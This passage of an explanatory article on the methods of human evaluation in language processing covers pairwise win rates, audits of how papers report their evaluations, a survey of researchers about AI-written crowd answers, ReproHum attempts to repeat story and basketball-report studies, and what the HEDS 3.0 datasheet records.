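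Longer lists of criteria are no more reliable. Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score documents against detailed checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The better document received the higher total score 54.2% of the time, whereas lawyers picked it 66.9% of the time when choosing directly between two documents. Scoring also took more than twice as long. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

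However, much of the direct choice's success came from length. If length accounts for two thirds of its 17-point advantage over chance, about 6 points remain, not much more than the checklists' 4 points. This comparison is rough because the checklist scores may also have benefited from length.

Someone who needs a single winner should decide what the summaries are for before collecting votes. A company that sends news alerts to phones might give conciseness half the weight, while a hospital that summarises patient records should probably reject any model that falls below a set accuracy standard, however well it does on everything else. If no particular use suggests the weights, a separate group of workers can choose which summary is better overall, which leaves the weighting to them. Either way, the win rate for each dimension should appear next to the combined result, so that readers with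 other priorities can work out their own result.

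## Audits of published evaluations and attempts to repeat them

Readers can judge the choices behind a win rate only if the paper describes them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers for 20 details that help readers interpret or repeat a human evaluation. The papers came from leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all reported human judgments of texts such as summaries, stories or chatbot answers. More than half gave seven details or fewer, and none gave all 20, although the coders counted even vague mentions. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to give 15 or 16.

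| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of texts or pairs judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | About 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | About 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Standard errors, confidence intervals or similar | 9% |
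| Data filtering, such as attention checks | 6% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Pairwise comparison appeared in 22% of the papers, about as often as rating scales. Among papers that reported the numbers, the most common panel size was three annotators and the median sample size was 170. If those were 170 independent pairwise comparisons, a study could reliably detect a win rate of 61% but not one of 55%. Majority vote was the most common way to settle disagreements, but only 38% of the papers that named a method used it, or about 11% of all papers.

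Reporting has probably improved since 2018, when 55% of the papers surveyed by van der Lee and colleagues gave the number of participants and 12.5% gave an agreement figure. However, the two surveys covered different kinds of papers.

### Unreported or undone

Mei and colleagues write that quality control is "rarely employed", but their coding could only establish that papers rarely mention it, since researchers sometimes run checks without reporting them. *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021) mentioned no quality checks in its crowd comparison of sports reports, but other researchers who tried to repeat the study learned that Puduppully and Lapata had run some.

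Attention checks are also less necessary in some studies. Many of the 284 papers used domain experts, students or the researchers themselves, and 65% named no recruitment platform. If all the data filtering took place in the 35% that did name one, 17% of those papers would have filtered their data, which is still low but nearly three times the rate across all 284.

The audit gives inconsistent figures for agreement in its own coding. Five people coded the papers, normally with one coder per paper. Before the main work, the team compared three coders' answers on five papers with the joint answers of the two lead researchers. The answers matched on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. But a sample paragraph in the same paper, offered as a model of good reporting, puts this agreement at 73%, with a kappa of 0.54. The kappas for multiple-choice questions differ more, at about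 0.5 in one place and 0.25 to 0.3 in the other.

Coding errors of this size make the exact percentages uncertain but don't change the general result. About 17 papers, or 6%, were found to mention data filtering. If the coders had missed a third of the papers that did, the true share would be 9%.

Mei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, to code the rest of their collection of 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025, and found similar reporting rates. This adds little, because they kept the model's answers to a question if they matched the human coders' answers on more than 75% of 125 test papers. For a detail that 6% of papers give, a program that always answered "no" would pass this test, matching about 94% of the time.

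The larger collection suggests that human evaluation is becoming less common. By the automatic count, 61% of papers on generating longer texts included it in 2023 and 43% in 2025. The count is imperfect, since a fifth of the papers selected automatically for hand coding did not qualify.

### What researchers do about AI-written answers

Surveys of researchers can reveal decisions that papers leave out. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 about written answers from crowd workers. Most respondents worked in language processing or related technical fields, and over half worked in Europe. Nine said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

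Of the 155 researchers who responded, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those researchers had noticed answers that seemed to come from AI. This 44% is the share of researchers who had ever noticed such answers, so it can't be compared with the rates that other studies measured on crowd platforms. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who had presumably run more studies. Researchers worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

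The 44 studies relied mostly on weak evidence that workers had used AI. In 28 of them, writing style and unusually fast completion raised suspicion. In nine, workers admitted using AI.

Nearly all of the 44 had expected workers to use AI, and 31 had taken precautions. Of these, 21 warned workers against it, 19 added attention checks, ten blocked copying and pasting, and six added a test to keep out bots. Ten others had expected AI use but done nothing, half of them because they didn't know what to do.

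The researchers surveyed also disagreed about what to do with suspect answers. Twenty-five excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them as normal data. Seventeen rejected submissions, and seven withheld payment. Researchers could name more than one response. Two laboratories that collected identical answers could therefore publish different datasets, and a reader would need to know their exclusion rules to understand why. The survey did not cover workers who let AI choose between two texts.

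### Repeating a majority vote on stories

ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, tested papers' descriptions of their human evaluations by trying to repeat the studies. It chose papers with usable materials and authors willing to help, so its cases were easier than most. Mahamood (2023), in *Reproduction of Human Evaluations in "It's not Rocket Science"*, cites an estimate that only 5% of papers could be repeated without significant barriers, or 20% with the authors' help.

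Mahamood repeated part of a study by Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz (2022). In the original study, Mechanical Turk workers read short stories containing an idiom or a simile and judged whether each of several continuations was plausible. People wrote some of the continuations, and three versions of the language model GPT-2 generated the others. Three workers judged each continuation, and the majority decided. The task was yes-or-no rather than pairwise, but it combined votes in the same way.

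The paper did not report how many workers took part or how they were selected. It also gave the sample as 50 stories per task instead of 25. The public files did not include the analysis code, the data files for setting up the tasks or the page that workers saw for idioms, and the page for similes had lost its formatting. Mahamood rebuilt what was missing, so the repeat was not exact.

The table shows the percentage of continuations that the majority found plausible.

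| Source of the continuation | Idioms, original | Idioms, repeat | Similes, original | Similes, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 81 | 88 | 84 |
| Basic GPT-2 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| Context version | 68 | 83 | 68 | 48 |
| Literal version | 48 | 67 | 76 | 64 |

The scores for people and basic GPT-2 barely changed, but those for the other two versions moved by 12 to 20 points. The four sources form six pairs each for idioms and similes. Of these 12 pairs, eight kept their order, three reversed and one became a tie. The context version was still better with idioms and the literal version with similes.

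Each of the 25 stories is worth four percentage points, so the context version's 20-point fall on similes is a net change of five stories. According to Mahamood, the idiom analysis used only 17 stories, but the published percentages don't fit that number. They would fit 12 or 24.

Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.68 in the original study to 0.39 in the repeat. Mahamood suspects that the two studies had different kinds of workers, but this can't be checked without a description of the original ones. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), a later overview of the project, lists four original workers for idioms and seven for similes, compared with 35 and 45 in the repeat. Agreement may have been higher in the original study simply because its few workers, who each judged many stories, had similar standards.

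### One comparison, two laboratories

Puduppully and Lapata had built Macro, a system that plans a report before writing it. Mechanical Turk workers compared its basketball reports with human ones and with those of three other systems: the neural networks ED+CC and RBF-2020, and a template that puts statistics into fixed sentences. Workers chose the better of two reports on grammaticality, coherence or conciseness, which here meant avoiding repetition. With 20 games, ten pairs per game, three workers per pair and three questions, the basketball part required 1,800 votes.

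Two teams repeated this part in 2023, one at Tilburg University (Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*) and one at the University of Illinois Chicago (Arvan and Parde, *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*). The original study and both repeats published wins minus losses, which the table converts into win rates over individual votes.

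| Source of the report | Coherence: original | Tilburg | Chicago | Conciseness: original | Tilburg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 50% | 56% | 65% | 49% | 53% |
| Macro | 55% | 50% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 52% |
| RBF-2020 | 52% | 45% | 55% | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| ED+CC | 46% | 42% | 46% | 48% | 37% | 48% |
| Template | 24% | 63% | 40% | 32% | 72% | 47% |

The template came last on every question in the original study and in Chicago, but first on every question in Tilburg. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that both their study and the original were too small. Small samples could explain the changes among the three neural systems, but not the template's 40-point swing, because each win rate is based on about 240 votes. The workers or the procedure must have differed in some important way.

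The Tilburg votes on conciseness are plausible. In the two games the researchers checked, the template's reports had no obvious repetition, while one of Macro's reports gave the same shooting percentages three times. The original workers may have disliked the template's identical sentence patterns and counted them as repetition.

The Chicago scores correlated at 0.90 with the original ones, but the leads were only about a third as large. Alpha was −0.01, compared with 0.47 in the original. Guessing could produce this combination. If two thirds of the votes were guesses, the leads would shrink to a third, and alpha would fall to roughly a ninth of its original value, or 0.05.

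Neither repeat supports the claim that mattered most to the original paper, that Macro writes better than its competitors. By the original significance test, Macro did not beat the other two neural systems on any of these questions in any of the three studies. (The paper also had other evidence, including automatic measures and a separate count of factual errors.)

### A check that removed the template's supporters

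The original researchers helped both teams, but important details were still missing. Nobody had recorded the exact quality checks, so the project reconstructed them from memory. The paper gave a single alpha for three questions and two sports, and its authors could not remember how they had calculated it. Both teams left out the baseball reports, the Tilburg team because it could not be sure how the original researchers had prepared them.

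The reconstructed coherence check barred workers from later batches if they preferred the template's report to the human one. This rule assumes the result the study was meant to test. Votes the barred workers had already cast stayed in the data.

The Chicago team ran its study after the Tilburg team and also barred everyone Tilburg had barred. People who liked the template had therefore been removed from its worker pool twice, which may be part of the reason the template did worse there. In both repeats, the template's win rate fell from conciseness to coherence to grammaticality, the order in which the teams asked the questions. It went from 72% to 63% to 59% in Tilburg, and from 47% to 40% to 38% in Chicago. A rule that removes workers who like the template would produce this pattern, but the template's strings of bracketed statistics could also have looked worst to workers judging grammar.

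The Tilburg completion times were of little use. The team expected each comparison to take 90 seconds, but workers kept each one open for an average of 74 minutes, probably because they accepted several tasks at once.

### Later repeats of comparisons

More recent attempts to repeat evaluations have been more successful. In a study by Hosking and Lapata (2021), crowd workers chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Two laboratories repeated the study with 120 workers each, and Belz and colleagues report that all six pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original study both times. The best system won about 79% of its comparisons each time.

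Gu and colleagues (2022) compared two systems that summarise long documents, and their result was less stable when repeated. One laboratory found the same winner as the original study, and the other found a tiny lead for the system that had originally lost. Each study used only four judges, and the two systems were close in both repeats.

Two other repeats used rankings of more than two texts. For a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, seven people picked the most and least informative of four summaries, and the repeat reproduced the order and almost the exact scores. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) collected rankings of three fact-checking explanations for each of 40 inputs, based on how much the explanations covered. Their results supported the original conclusions.

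Belz and colleagues also compared methods across three years of repeats. Their main measure is how much a score varies between studies, as a percentage of its average. The median was 20 for experiments in which people compared texts and 18 for those in which they rated texts directly. The means, 16 and 23, seem to favour comparison, but two very unstable rating experiments raised the second. The measure can also fail to show a reversed ranking. It was 20 to 22 for the basketball comparisons, which counts as "medium", although the worst system in one study was the best in another.

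The number of judges may matter more. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more judges, 13 had a variation below 23. The experiments also differed in their questions and in the gaps between systems, so this pattern does not establish that having more judges reduces variation.

### What a reader needs to know

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a standard form for describing studies like these. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version and recommends that researchers complete it before collecting data. The form covers most of what was missing from the two original papers but has gaps that matter for pairwise studies.

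| Detail | Why it matters | In HEDS 3.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, and how the researchers chose them | Mahamood had to correct the number of stories | Yes |
| Exact question, definition and answer options | "Conciseness" meant avoiding repetition | Yes |
| The page that workers saw | It was missing for idioms | Yes |
| Recruitment and entry requirements | Mahamood could not match the original workers | Yes, in free text |
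| Number of workers | Four people may agree more than 35 do | Yes, but without excluded workers |
| Votes per pair | Panel size changes a majority win rate | No separate question |
| Left–right order | The original basketball study kept it fixed for each pair | No separate question |
| Quality checks and the rule for failing | The basketball checks survived only in memory | Yes |
| Responses rejected, excluded and replaced | Removing people can change the winner | No separate question |
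| How votes become scores, including ties | The rule can change a ranking | Yes, in free text |
| Agreement, and how the researchers calculated it | The original alpha of 0.47 can't be checked | Yes |
| Individual votes and analysis code | Others can then try different rules | A link to shared resources |

The form's most serious gap is that it does not record how many evaluators were excluded. Researchers are told to leave these evaluators out of their count, so they could remove a quarter of their workers and still answer every question correctly without revealing how many they lost. The paper by Gienapp and colleagues, though otherwise detailed, also omits this number.

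The form asks about payment but not the amount. It does ask for a power analysis and a measure of how far workers agree with their own earlier answers.

Belz and Thomson admit that the form takes time, especially the first time. A full form can go in an appendix, but the essential facts need only a short paragraph. If 130 workers had taken part in the invented study of news summaries, its result for informativeness could read:

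On Prolific, 130 workers compared summaries of 100 randomly chosen news articles and picked the one that conveyed more of the article's important content. They could not choose a tie, and left–right order was random. Workers earned $0.60 per response, which took about three minutes. Of 400 paid responses, 100 failed a comprehension check about the article and were replaced with responses from new workers, leaving three votes per article. B won 58 of 100 majority votes (95% interval 48–68%) and 165 of 300 individual votes (55%, interval 48–62%). Including the failed responses, B won 215 of 400 votes (53.8%). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 after exclusions. The appendix contains the instructions, the checks and every vote.
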